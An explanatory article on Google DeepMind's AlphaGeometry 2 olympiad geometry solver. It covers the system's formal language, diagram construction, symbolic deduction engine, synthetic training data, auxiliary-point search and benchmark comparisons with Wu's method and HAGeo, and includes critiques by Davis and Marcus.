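# AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind's solver for olympiad geometry

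## Olympiad geometry and the first AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry 2 is a Google DeepMind program that solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for high-school students. Language models propose extra points for the diagram, and a rule-based engine does the deduction. The program has solved 42 of 50 past IMO geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medalist, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025).

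This division of labor comes from AlphaGeometry 1, which DeepMind released in January 2024 as "AlphaGeometry". Most of the changes in AlphaGeometry 2 fix weaknesses in the first version.

### What the problems ask for

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) face six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day and no calculators. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and usually two of the six are geometry. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, each problem is worth up to 7 points, and full marks require a complete and correct argument. About half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve wins gold.

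Problem 2 of the 2010 IMO is a typical olympiad geometry problem. Triangle ABC has incenter I (the center of the circle that touches all three sides) and a circumcircle (the circle through all three corners). The line AI meets the circumcircle again at D. A point E lies on the arc BDC and a point F on the side BC, so that the angles BAF and CAE are equal and smaller than half of angle BAC. G is the midpoint of IF. The task is to prove that the lines EI and DG meet on the circumcircle. A careful drawing suggests that they do, but the proof has to cover every such triangle.

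Most steps in an olympiad geometry proof are small and standard, such as using equal angles to show that two triangles are similar, and then that their sides are in proportion. Often these steps are not enough to reach the conclusion. The solver then has to add an *auxiliary point*, one that the problem does not mention, and use it to continue the proof.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry 1, illustrates this with a theorem from early school geometry. If a triangle ABC has AB = AC, then the angles at B and C are equal. To prove this, add D, the midpoint of BC, and compare the smaller triangles ABD and ACD. They have AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and the side AD in common. The three sides of one triangle equal the three sides of the other, so the triangles are congruent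 and angle ABD equals angle ACD. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

Once D is added, the rest of the proof is routine deduction, which computers do well. With a fixed set of points, a program can derive every conclusion its rules allow and eventually finish. Choosing which points to add is harder, because there are infinitely many candidates and a hard problem may need several in succession. Researchers have been trying to automate this choice since the first geometry provers of 1959.

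### Two older ways to automate a proof

Algebraic methods avoid this difficulty by replacing geometric reasoning with algebra. They give every point coordinates, turn the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The best known is Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun introduced in the late 1970s.

The isosceles triangle shows the idea. Put B at $(0, 0)$, C at $(c, 0)$ and A at $(x, y)$. The premise AB = AC becomes $x^2 + y^2 = (x - c)^2 + y^2$, which simplifies to

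$$c(2x - c) = 0.$$

The angles at B and C have tangents $y/x$ and $y/(c - x)$, so the conclusion that they are equal becomes

$$y(c - 2x) = 0.$$

Multiplying the left side of the conclusion by $c$ gives $-y$ times the left side of the premise. So the conclusion holds whenever the premise does, provided that $c$ is not zero, which means that B and C are different points. The proof uses no midpoint. Wu's method does the same for larger systems. It repeatedly divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the premises, and the theorem follows if the remainder is zero. It also produces side conditions such as $c \neq 0$ automatically.

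The method can in principle decide any problem whose premises and conclusion are algebraic equations, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of time or memory, and the output explains little to a human reader. *AlphaGeometry*, DeepMind's announcement of the first system (Trinh and Luong, 2024), quotes Evan Chen, a coach and former IMO gold medalist, who described the brute-force coordinate approach as "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation".

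Synthetic methods use only points, lines and circles. The program has a list of rules of the form "if these facts are true, so is this one" and applies them repeatedly to the figure. A student can read the resulting chain of steps and check it. But these rules only relate existing points, so programmers wrote heuristics by hand for adding new ones. For example, when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one heuristic extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. Such a collection contains only the tricks that somebody thought of and managed to write down as rules.

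Chervonyi and colleagues say DeepMind chose the synthetic route because it is closer to how people reason and its lessons should transfer better to other fields. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, arguing that similarity to human reasoning is different from generality and that researchers have dismissed algebra too early. Their results give their argument some support. Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems in their test, with up to 48 hours allowed for each. Sinha and colleagues used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each. AlphaGeometry 1 had failed to solve two of those 15.

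### AlphaGeometry 1 as a loop

AlphaGeometry 1 keeps the rules and replaces the handwritten heuristics with a language model. Its symbolic engine, DDAR (Deductive Database Arithmetic Reasoning), has two parts that take turns. One applies geometric rules. The other treats angles, ratios and distances as unknowns in linear equations and works out which further equalities follow. Together they compute the *deduction closure*: all the facts that the engine can derive from the given premises with its fixed rules. On a problem, the program then proceeds like this:

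1. The engine computes the deduction closure of the problem's premises.
2. If the goal is among the derived facts, the program traces back the steps that led to it and prints them as a proof.
3. If the goal is missing, the language model takes the problem statement and any earlier constructions as input and proposes one new point, for example "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram".
4. The engine runs again on the larger figure, and the loop repeats.

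For the isosceles triangle, the engine stalls once, the model adds the midpoint, and the engine completes the proof. Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO required three auxiliary points and 109 logical steps.

The model's first suggestion is often useless, so the program explores many lines at once using beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most promising candidates at each step. The program keeps 512 candidates, generates 32 new proposals from each, and runs for at most 16 rounds.

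A bad proposal wastes time but should not produce a false proof, since the engine does all the deducing. That depends on the engine's code being correct. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, checked the published proofs and found an error in the one for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. Its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step establishes.

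Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a machine can use, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data for the language model. They created nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on each, and traced each derived fact back to the premises and steps it needed. Sometimes the proof of a fact uses points that the fact itself does not depend on. In one example, the proof that line HA is perpendicular to line BC uses two further points, D and E, which are not needed to define either line. D and E are therefore auxiliary points, and the language model learns from such examples when to add them.

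After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained auxiliary points. They trained the model on the whole set, then again on the 9 million with auxiliary points. None of the test problems appeared in the data.

### How well it did

The test set, IMO-AG-30, is the 30 IMO problems since 2000 that AlphaGeometry 1's language could express. The table combines the results of Trinh and colleagues with the later figure for Wu's method and the human averages.

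| Solver | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method (Trinh and colleagues) | 10 |
| Full engine, no auxiliary points | 14 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | 15 |
| Average IMO contestant | 15.2 |
| Engine with points from handwritten heuristics | 18 |
| Average silver medalist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 1 | 25 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 |

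If the faulty proof does not count, AlphaGeometry 1's score is 24. Either way, its score is above the average silver medalist's and slightly below the average gold medalist's.

On these numbers, the language model accounts for 11 of the solved problems. Its specialized training seems to matter a great deal, because GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, added only one. With a much smaller search, using a beam of 8 instead of 512, AlphaGeometry 1 still solved 21 problems.

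Duan and colleagues also solved 25 of the 30 problems, but by adding auxiliary points at random, without a neural network. With heuristics that favor points where several lines or circles meet, they solved 28. The comparison is imperfect because they had rebuilt the engine. Their version runs about 20 times faster and can handle two names for the same point, which the original could not. Without auxiliary points, though, it solves only 15 problems, barely more than the original, so the gain came from trying thousands of constructions quickly. This suggests that adding points helps on IMO-AG-30, and that a fast engine with many guesses could also have achieved a good part of what the trained model did.

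### Three limits

A test set limited to problems that the program's language can express overstates the program's ability. Chervonyi and colleagues later formalized all 45 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024 as 50 problems, splitting some in two. AlphaGeometry 1 solves 27 problems, or 54%, of this larger set, called IMO-AG-50. The average bronze medalist scores 27.1 on the same set.

Most of the shortfall comes from the language. It could express only 66% of the problems, which is 33 of the 50. So of the 23 that AlphaGeometry 1 did not solve, 17 were problems that nobody could even enter, and only 6 defeated the search. (Trinh and colleagues had put the coverage at 75%, but they left combinatorial geometry out of the count.)

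The language had nine kinds of basic statement, such as "these two lines are parallel" or "these four points lie on one circle". It could not pose a question like "find the angle", describe what happens as a point moves, or express a general linear equation between angles or lengths. It therefore could not state the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, which asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), an outside team that rewrote the engine as *Newclid*, point out that AlphaGeometry 1 could not use the Pythagorean theorem either.

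The engine's speed was another constraint. The program runs the engine again for each proposed point, so a slow engine limits how many proposals the program can try. It also limits how much training data the team can generate. On a set of 25 IMO problems that need auxiliary points, the new engine finishes its computations in 3.4 seconds, compared with about 1,180 seconds for the old one.

The language model had 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which was tiny even by the standards of early 2024. Its input was only the problem statement and the points added so far. It did not receive what the engine had derived, so it had to propose a useful point without any information about where the deduction had stalled.

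### From the first version to the second

Trinh and colleagues published AlphaGeometry 1 in *Nature* on January 17, 2024, and DeepMind released the code and model with it. On July 25, 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry 2 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, together with AlphaProof, a separate system that handled the algebra and number theory in that year's silver-medal-level result. Chervonyi and colleagues posted a technical paper on AlphaGeometry 2 in February 2025, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in October 2025.

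## Translating a problem, drawing it and deducing facts

Before AlphaGeometry 2 looks for auxiliary points, it needs the problem in its formal language, a diagram with coordinates for every point, and all the facts the symbolic engine can derive from the premises. DeepMind changed the method for producing each of these after the first version.

### The formal language

In formal notation, the theorem about isosceles triangles has these parts:

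| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `triangle a b c` | A, B and C are the corners of a triangle |
| `a b = a c` | AB = AC |
| `?` | the goal comes next |
| `eqangle b a b c c b c a` | the angle from line BA to line BC equals the angle from line CB to line CA |

A basic statement like the one in the last row is a *predicate*, a name followed by the points it applies to. The order of the points matters because the angles are directed. A directed angle is the counterclockwise turn from one line to another, ignoring half turns. If B is on the left, C is on the right and A is above them, with base angles of 45 degrees, the turn from BA to BC is 135 degrees, and so is the turn from CB to CA. If the predicate ended in `c a c b` instead, the second turn would be 45 degrees and the statement would be false.

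AlphaProof, the companion system for algebra and number theory, works in Lean, a general-purpose language for computer-checked proofs. Geometry needed its own language because Lean's library had gaps in topics such as incircles and congruence. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the 2025 paper on AlphaProof, these gaps made it impractical even to state many olympiad problems.

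Chervonyi and colleagues extended AlphaGeometry 1's language in four ways:

- Problems can now ask for a value. `acompute a b c d` means "find the angle between AB and CD", and `rcompute` does the same for the ratio of two lengths. Problem 4 of the 2009 IMO needs this.
- Problems can contain linear equations with any number of terms. One new predicate handles angles, one handles distances and one handles logarithms of distances, which covers products such as AB · CD = EF².
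- Points can move. In `coll a * * : X`, each asterisk stands for a fixed point that the problem does not name. The predicate means that A stays in line with two fixed points as X moves, so A moves along a fixed line. The language has 11 types of statement like this, including "this circle always passes through a fixed point" and "this distance never changes".
- A point can have three or more conditions. AlphaGeometry 1 allowed at most two.

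The 2024 geometry problem needs the linear equations because its goal is ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°. Each angle is the difference between the directions of two lines, so the goal becomes one linear equation in the directions of IK, IL, PX and PY.

Together these changes raised the language's coverage of IMO-AG-50 from 66% to 88%, or 44 of the 50 problems. The other six involve three-dimensional figures, inequalities, non-linear equations or a variable number of points (a problem about *n* points, for any *n*). For inequalities alone, Chervonyi and colleagues list about 80 rules that the engine would need, many of them about which point lies between two others or whether three points run clockwise. One of the simpler rules is that if AB is longer than AC in triangle ABC, the angle at C is larger than the angle at B.

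### From English to formal notation

Putting a problem into this language is harder than translating it from English into French, because the translator often has to restate the problem in a different form and decide what an ambiguous phrase means. People did this work at the 2024 IMO, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after it received the formal version.

To automate the translation, Chervonyi and colleagues translated several dozen problems by hand and gave them as examples to Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Gemini translates each new problem five times, and a sixth call merges the five answers into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express, and Gemini made almost no mistakes on the easier ones. The February 2025 version of the paper reported about the same success rate, 30 of 39.

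A wrong translation can go unnoticed, because the engine tries to prove whatever theorem it receives. Even a correct proof can then miss part of the original problem. Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO asks for a proof that a point P lies on the side BC, between B and C. AlphaGeometry 1 proved a more general theorem that places P on the line BC. Trinh and colleagues point out that this theorem does not guarantee that P lies between B and C.

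Results with other language models are similar. In *NL2AGBench*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on translating 48 problems into AlphaGeometry 1's language. The best closed models succeeded on at least 85% of the problems, while the largest open model stayed below 46% even with an optimized prompt. Some errors broke the grammar, such as giving a reflection two points when it needs three. Others changed the meaning. For example, one translation put a triangle's right angle at A but made the goal to prove that it was at B.

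These scores probably overstate how well the models translate. Most of the 48 problems are easier than IMO problems, and Xiao and colleagues excluded problems that took AlphaGeometry too long to run. They also counted a translation as successful if AlphaGeometry accepted and ran it, so a model could pass by turning the problem into a different theorem.

### Drawing the diagram

Many geometric rules have side conditions that are tedious to derive but easy to check on a drawing, such as two points being distinct or two triangles having the same orientation. AlphaGeometry 2 checks these conditions using the coordinates in its diagram and lists them in the proof. Strictly speaking, a proof that relies on such a check applies only to figures where the check gives the same result.

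AlphaGeometry 1 could draw its diagrams one point at a time. Each condition put the new point on a line or a circle, and with at most two conditions, the program could place the point where the two crossed. This breaks down for a problem about a triangle ABC whose incenter I satisfies IA = 2IB. The angle bisectors already determine I, so the extra condition restricts the triangle itself. If $r$ is the radius of the inscribed circle, then $IA = r/\sin(A/2)$ and $IB = r/\sin(B/2)$, and the condition becomes

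$$\sin(B/2) = 2\sin(A/2).$$

A random triangle almost never satisfies this. A person could use the formula to choose suitable angles, but there is no general method for finding such a formula.

Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO is harder to draw. P and Q lie on two sides of a triangle ABC, and the line PQ must be tangent to the circle through the midpoints of BP, CQ and PQ. Moving P also moves the circle, and some triangles have no suitable P and Q. *Automatically Building Diagrams for Olympiad Geometry Problems* (Krueger, Han and Selsam, 2020) handled such cases by adjusting all the points together until every condition held. The program drew 94% of 36 IMO problems, averaging 27 seconds per problem.

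AlphaGeometry 2 builds on their method. It treats the coordinates of all the points as unknowns and writes each condition $c$ as an equation $f_c = 0$. For IA = 2IB, the function could be $f_c = |IA| - 2|IB|$. The program then looks for coordinates that make a penalty as small as possible. The main part of the penalty is

$$\sum_{c} f_c^2 \;+\; \sum_{A \neq B} \frac{1}{|AB|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The squares vanish when every condition holds. The fractions become large when two distinct points come close together, which stops the program from satisfying the conditions by shrinking the whole figure to a dot. Further terms keep the figure from growing too large and enforce conditions on the orientation of points.

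The search starts from ten rough drawings at once. In some attempts the program scatters the points at random, and in others it places them one by one on the lines and circles already determined. It then improves each drawing by gradient descent, repeatedly moving all the points a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. Gradient descent gets close to a solution, but DeepMind had trouble making it precise enough. The program therefore uses the Gauss-Newton-Levenberg method, a standard technique for solving systems of non-linear equations, to finish the drawings that came close. If every drawing fails, the program starts again from new positions.

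This procedure found diagrams for 43 of the 44 problems within an hour. The February 2025 version had found 41, one of which, for Problem 6 of the 2011 IMO, took 400 minutes on 3,333 parallel processes.

The conditions used to draw the diagram include the goal, so the diagram is not evidence that the theorem is true. Krueger and colleagues left the goal out and tested their diagrams by checking whether it held, which it did in 86% of the cases they could check.

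### Turning geometry into linear equations

Given the formal problem and the diagram, the engine computes the deduction closure. Much of this work is algebra with linear equations. The engine gives each line a direction, measured from the horizontal, and treats an angle as the difference between two directions. If AB is perpendicular to CD and CD is perpendicular to EF, the two differences of 90 degrees add up to 180 degrees, so AB and EF are parallel. Because the algebra produces such conclusions automatically, the new engine, DDAR2, has no separate rules about parallel and perpendicular lines.

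Equal ratios are not linear equations, but logarithms turn them into linear equations. The statement AB/CD = EF/GH becomes

$$\log AB - \log CD = \log EF - \log GH.$$

For example, suppose that four lengths satisfy $p/q = q/r$ and $p/s = s/r$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$2\log q = \log p + \log r, \qquad 2\log s = \log p + \log r.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\log q = \log s$, so $q = s$. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, carries out such subtractions systematically. The engine puts all its equations into a table with one column for each unknown, simplifies the table, and reads off the new equalities. These may allow the engine to apply more geometric rules, and it adds their conclusions to the table as new equations.

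AlphaGeometry 1 already worked this way. The method can't express the Pythagorean theorem as a linear equation, because the theorem adds squares of lengths, and the engine's length equations are linear either in lengths or in their logarithms. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a fix. Harmonic, an AI company, built a similar engine called Yuclid for its own olympiad system and added a table for squared lengths, where the Pythagorean theorem is a linear equation.

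### A faster engine

The old engine, DDAR1, spent much of its time trying each geometric rule on all combinations of points to find where it applied. In the worst case, its search for similar triangles among $N$ points took on the order of $N^8$ steps, or about 26 billion for 20 points.

DDAR2 replaces this with *hashing*. The engine computes a key for each item and files the item under that key, which puts matching items together without comparing every pair. To find similar triangles, it goes through every set of three points (only 1,140 sets for 20 points) and uses the triangle's shape as the key. When two triangles have the same key, they are similar.

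To find four points on a circle, the engine takes every point X and every segment AB and stores X under a key made of A, B and the angle AXB. If another point Y has the same key, the angles AXB and AYB are equal, and A, B, X and Y lie on one circle. One test is enough because the engine uses directed angles, which count as equal if they differ by 180 degrees. Ordinary angles would require two tests, because AXB and AYB are equal when X and Y are on the same side of AB but add up to 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides.

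The engine makes each key by algebraically reducing an angle or length to a standard symbolic form, using the equations it has so far. The keys do not depend on measurements of the diagram, so two angles get the same key only if the engine can already prove that they are equal.

DeepMind also rewrote the Gaussian elimination in C++, a fast programming language. In the timing test on 25 IMO problems, the better algorithm and the C++ code together cut the average time from 1,179.57 seconds to 3.45 seconds, making DDAR2 about 340 times faster than DDAR1.

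The new engine is hardly better at deduction than DDAR1, and DeepMind intended their logical strength to be about the same. Without auxiliary points, it solves 16 of the 50 problems, while DDAR1 solves 14.

Harmonic's results suggest that an engine can reach such speeds without DeepMind's resources. Yuclid is up to 500 times faster than AlphaGeometry 1's engine, according to *Aristotle*. Given ready-made diagrams, it runs through the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core and solves 17 of them. Harmonic has published the code.

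### Two names for one point

DDAR1 could not accept two points with different names and the same position, which ruled out a useful method of proof. Suppose that lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle ω. A direct proof may be hard, because nothing connects X to the circle yet. It is often easier to start with a point on the circle:

1. Construct a point X′ where line *a* meets ω.
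2. Prove that X′ lies on line *b*.
3. Now X and X′ both lie on *a* and on *b*. Two different lines have at most one point in common, so X′ = X.
4. Since X′ lies on ω, so does X.

Proving that X′ lies on *b* tends to be easier because X′ is on the circle from the beginning, so theorems about equal angles in a circle apply to it.

Problem 2 of the 2010 IMO has this form. The task is to prove that the lines EI and DG meet on the circumcircle. If X′ is the second point where EI meets the circumcircle, the task becomes proving that X′, D and G lie on one line.

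X′ has the same coordinates as X, so DDAR1 could not handle the construction. DDAR2 can, and once it proves that the points coincide, it can apply every fact about one to the other. The language model still has to propose X′ as an auxiliary point.

### Objections from Davis and Marcus

In February 2025, soon after DeepMind posted the paper, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote in *AlphaGeometry2* that the system was very impressive but the claim of gold-medalist performance was too strong. They argued that contestants have to understand a problem in ordinary language, while AlphaGeometry 2 received its problems already translated by hand. Gemini had translated only 30 of the 50 problems at that point, so a system that started from English could solve at most 60% of them.

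In the later journal version, Chervonyi and colleagues report that the fully automatic system solved Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, that year's geometry problem, from natural language in 20 seconds. This is only one problem. Of the 50 older problems, 33 were translated automatically, which raises the system's maximum score to 33, or 66%. Even if it solved all 33, it would score slightly below the average silver medalist's 33.9, so the score of 42 depends on human translators.

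A better translator would raise the limit on how many problems the system can solve, without any change to its other parts. But translation now matters less for the contest as a whole. At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind (2025) reached a gold-medal score with Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model that solved five of the six problems and wrote its solutions in ordinary language.

Davis and Marcus also objected that the formal language is too narrow. Many basic geometric concepts never appear in IMO problems, so a language can cover nearly all of those problems and still be unable to express questions that a good high-school student would find easy. This objection stands, because the limits that Chervonyi and colleagues list exclude some elementary facts, such as the theorem that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, or the formula for the angle sum of a polygon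 with *n* sides. A better translator would not help with these. Chervonyi and colleagues describe adding the missing topics as a substantial undertaking, and the language's coverage stayed at 88% between the February and October versions of their paper.

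## Choosing auxiliary points

Like AlphaGeometry 1, AlphaGeometry 2 uses a language model to add points whenever the engine can't complete a proof, but DeepMind changed the training data, the models and the search.

### Making the training data

As in AlphaGeometry 1, DeepMind trains the models on theorems it generates itself. It runs the engine on random diagrams, then traces each derived fact back to the premises required to derive it.

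Tracing back can leave unnecessary points in a problem. AlphaGeometry 1 tried removing different subsets of points and reran the engine each time, but 20 points have more than a million subsets. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, AlphaGeometry 2 instead tries removing each point once, reruns the engine, and restores the point only if the proof fails, so 20 points take 20 runs. It starts with points that no other point depends on, so that it can still construct the rest. The result may not be the smallest possible set, but every remaining point is necessary.

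Because the method needed less computation, larger diagrams became practical. AlphaGeometry 2's random diagrams are up to twice as large as before, and its proofs have up to ten times as many steps. The dataset grew from 100 million theorems to about 300 million, and the share with auxiliary points rose from 9% to 50%. This raised the number of training examples with auxiliary points from 9 million to roughly 150 million.

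The new data also include theorems about moving points. The program records which other points control the position of each point in a diagram. Suppose the engine proves that A, B and C lie on one line, and moving a point X changes C but not A or B. Then C stays on the fixed line AB as X moves. The program turns this into a problem whose goal is to prove that C stays on some fixed line. A and B become auxiliary points because the line isn't specified in the problem.

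### The language models

The models use a Gemini-based design called a *mixture of experts*, in which each piece of the input passes through only some parts of the network. The largest of the main models has 3.3 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as AlphaGeometry 1's. DeepMind trained them in three ways:

- from scratch, on the synthetic theorems in formal notation
- starting from a Gemini model that had already learned from public mathematics datasets, and continuing on the synthetic theorems in English
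- from scratch, with a picture of the diagram as additional input

None of the language model variants beat the others on IMO problems. The model already trained on mathematics was better at predicting proofs at first, but the advantage disappeared after about 200 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of further training. The 3.3-billion-parameter models solved about as many problems as smaller ones.

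The pictures did not help on their own either. Chervonyi and colleagues suspect that IMO diagrams are too crowded, and the models already receive much of the same information as text. But *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit. Its 2-billion-parameter model solved 29 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 with pictures and 28 without.

However, DeepMind's variants proposed somewhat different points, and combining them solved more problems. The full system therefore runs several models on the same problem.

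All the models train on complete proofs, but AlphaGeometry 2 uses only the auxiliary points they generate. Without the engine, the models cannot produce a complete proof of an IMO problem, although most of the individual steps they generate are valid.

### Facts from the engine

AlphaGeometry 2's models, unlike AlphaGeometry 1's, receive three sets of facts along with the problem:

- $S_1$: facts that the engine can derive from the premises
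- $S_2$: facts that it can derive from the premises if it also assumes the goal
- $S_3$: facts that hold numerically in the diagram

Each set contains the one before it, so the program lists $S_1$ first, then what $S_2$ adds, then what $S_3$ adds.

The additions in $S_2$ help with working backward. In Problem 2 of the 2010 IMO, the goal is to prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on the circumcircle of ABC. If the engine assumes this, it can derive that the angles AXB and ACB are equal. Conversely, proving that the angles are equal would prove the goal, so a point that connects them would be useful. The additions in $S_3$ are true statements that the engine cannot derive even when it assumes the goal, and they may also suggest what is missing. Chervonyi and colleagues do not report how many problems depend on this extra information.

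### Several searches at once

AlphaGeometry 2 runs several beam searches in parallel, using different models, whereas AlphaGeometry 1 ran only one. Some searches add one new point per step, as before, while others let the model add any number of points in one step. A third type fixes how the description of a new point begins to vary the attempts, dividing them equally among equal lengths, shared lines, shared circles and perpendiculars. Some searches are narrow and deep, with a beam of 64 and up to ten steps, and others are wide and shallow, with a beam of 512 and four steps.

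The searches also share results through a common database. After each failed attempt, the program saves any newly proved facts about the original problem there, but leaves out facts about the auxiliary point. Sharing these facts is sound because adding a point does not change the original figure. If a midpoint helps to prove that two of the original angles are equal, they are also equal in searches that never add the midpoint. DeepMind calls the method a Shared Knowledge Ensemble of Search Trees. As soon as one search finds a proof, all of them stop.

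### How much search the problems need

AlphaGeometry 2 needs auxiliary points for 26 of the problems it solves. Chervonyi and colleagues tested how many of these the models solve with little or no search. The last two rows of the table are the totals for a single search tree (38) and the full system (42), minus the 16 problems that the engine solves alone.

| Method | Solved, out of 26 |
|---|---|
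| One answer, always taking the likeliest next token | 2 |
| 32 random samples, no search tree | 9 |
| One search tree | 22 |
| Several trees with shared facts | 26 |

The model's first choice of auxiliary points is rarely enough. Sampling must be random enough to produce different proposals, but too much randomness leads to statements that break the formal language's grammar.

For a single tree, the best setting was a beam of 128, a depth of 4 and 32 samples per candidate. A wider beam or more samples solved no further problems. The paper does not give the number of engine runs, but the maximum follows from these settings. The first step tests 32 proposals. All 32 fit in the beam, so the second step tests 32 × 32. After that the beam is full, and the last two steps test 128 × 32 each:

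$$32 + 1{,}024 + 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 = 9{,}248.$$

In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a higher figure of 16,384 because they count all four steps as full.

Making 9,248 runs in a row would take about five days with the old engine and about 21 minutes with the new one. These estimates assume that the times in DeepMind's speed test are totals for all 25 problems, so that one run took about 47 seconds with the old engine and 0.14 seconds with the new one. Duan and colleagues separately found that the old engine averaged 43 seconds per problem on IMO-AG-30, which is consistent with this assumption.

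### Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO

The geometry problem at the 2024 IMO shows how much a single point can do. Triangle ABC has AB < AC < BC, incenter I and an incircle, the circle that touches all three sides. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches it. The line AI meets the circumcircle again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that

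$$\angle KIL + \angle YPX = 180^\circ.$$

Midpoints and incenters rarely produce useful angles together, so contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI with angle AEB = 90°. Google DeepMind and the later paper name the main similar triangles but leave out most of the calculation with ratios. One way to fill it in is this:

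1. Both BC and the parallel through Y touch the incircle, so YI bisects the angle between them. BI bisects the angle at B. These two angles add up to 180° because of the parallel lines, so their halves add up to 90°, and angle BIY is a right angle. For the same reason, so is angle CIX.
2. Triangles ABE and YBI both have a right angle and share the angle at B, so they are similar. Triangles AEI and CIX are similar too, because both have a right angle and an angle equal to half of angle ACB. The second pair gives AE/CI = AI/CX.
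3. L is the midpoint of the longest side of the right triangle AEB, so LA = LE. It is a standard fact that PI = PC. The angles ALE and IPC both equal angle ABC, so the triangles ALE and IPC are similar, and AL/CP = AE/CI.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give AL/CP = AI/CX. The angles LAI and PCX are also equal, since both are half of angle BAC. Triangles ALI and CPX are therefore similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.
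5. Exchanging B with C, K with L, and X with Y gives ∠AIK = ∠BYP. (This shortcut amounts to using a second point like E on the line CI. AlphaGeometry 2 gets by with E alone, using more ratios.)
6. The points on BC lie in the order B, X, Y, C, so ∠CXP and ∠BYP are two angles of the triangle PXY. They add up to ∠AIL + ∠AIK = ∠KIL. The third angle is ∠YPX, so the sum is 180°.

(The paper prints angle CPX instead of CXP in step 4. This must be a slip, because its own similar triangles give CXP.)

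Point E helps in step 3 because it puts L, which is otherwise only the midpoint of a side, in a triangle similar to triangle IPC.

### The dispute over creativity

Chervonyi and colleagues write that their geometry experts and IMO medalists see "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry 2's solutions. They describe three examples besides the 2024 problem. The most elaborate was proposed for the 2009 IMO but not chosen. The task is to prove that a triangle ABC with incenter I is equilateral if the incenters of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle. The DeepMind team knew only solutions that used computation or proof by contradiction. AlphaGeometry 2 added 13 points, most of them centers of circles, and found a solution that uses only angles and ratios. One of the 13 was the same as a point already in the problem.

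Davis and Marcus accept that the system found ingenious solutions, some of them apparently new. But they question whether "creative" is the right word for something that may be "merely novel or different", and they see no reason to call it superhuman. They also ask how many solutions "many" refers to, since the version of the paper they read gave three examples.

Their doubts are reasonable, because a program that tests thousands of points without a person's preference for natural-looking ones will sometimes succeed with a strange one. An unusual proof is therefore weak evidence of creativity. HAGeo, which Duan and colleagues built without a neural network, solved the same 2024 problem within 20 seconds. It also solved Problem 6 of the 2008 IMO with two added points, while AlphaGeometry 2 needed more than ten, according to Zhu and colleagues.

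### Is a language model needed?

HAGeo first runs its engine on the problem as given. If that fails, it makes thousands of separate attempts, each with up to six added points. It uses the diagram's coordinates to look for promising points, such as one where three lines meet or a midpoint that also lies on a circle. It picks among these at random and mixes in some completely random constructions.

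HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. The score for completely random points was 25 in the December 2025 version of the study and 24 in the version Duan and colleagues published in July 2026. The lower score still equals AlphaGeometry 1's if its faulty proof is excluded.

Since 21 of these 30 problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 problems that users of a Chinese olympiad platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The table shows how many problems each method solved. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

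| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry 1 | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

With 8,192 attempts, choosing points at random solved 218 problems and HAGeo's heuristics solved 287, but HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 hardest.

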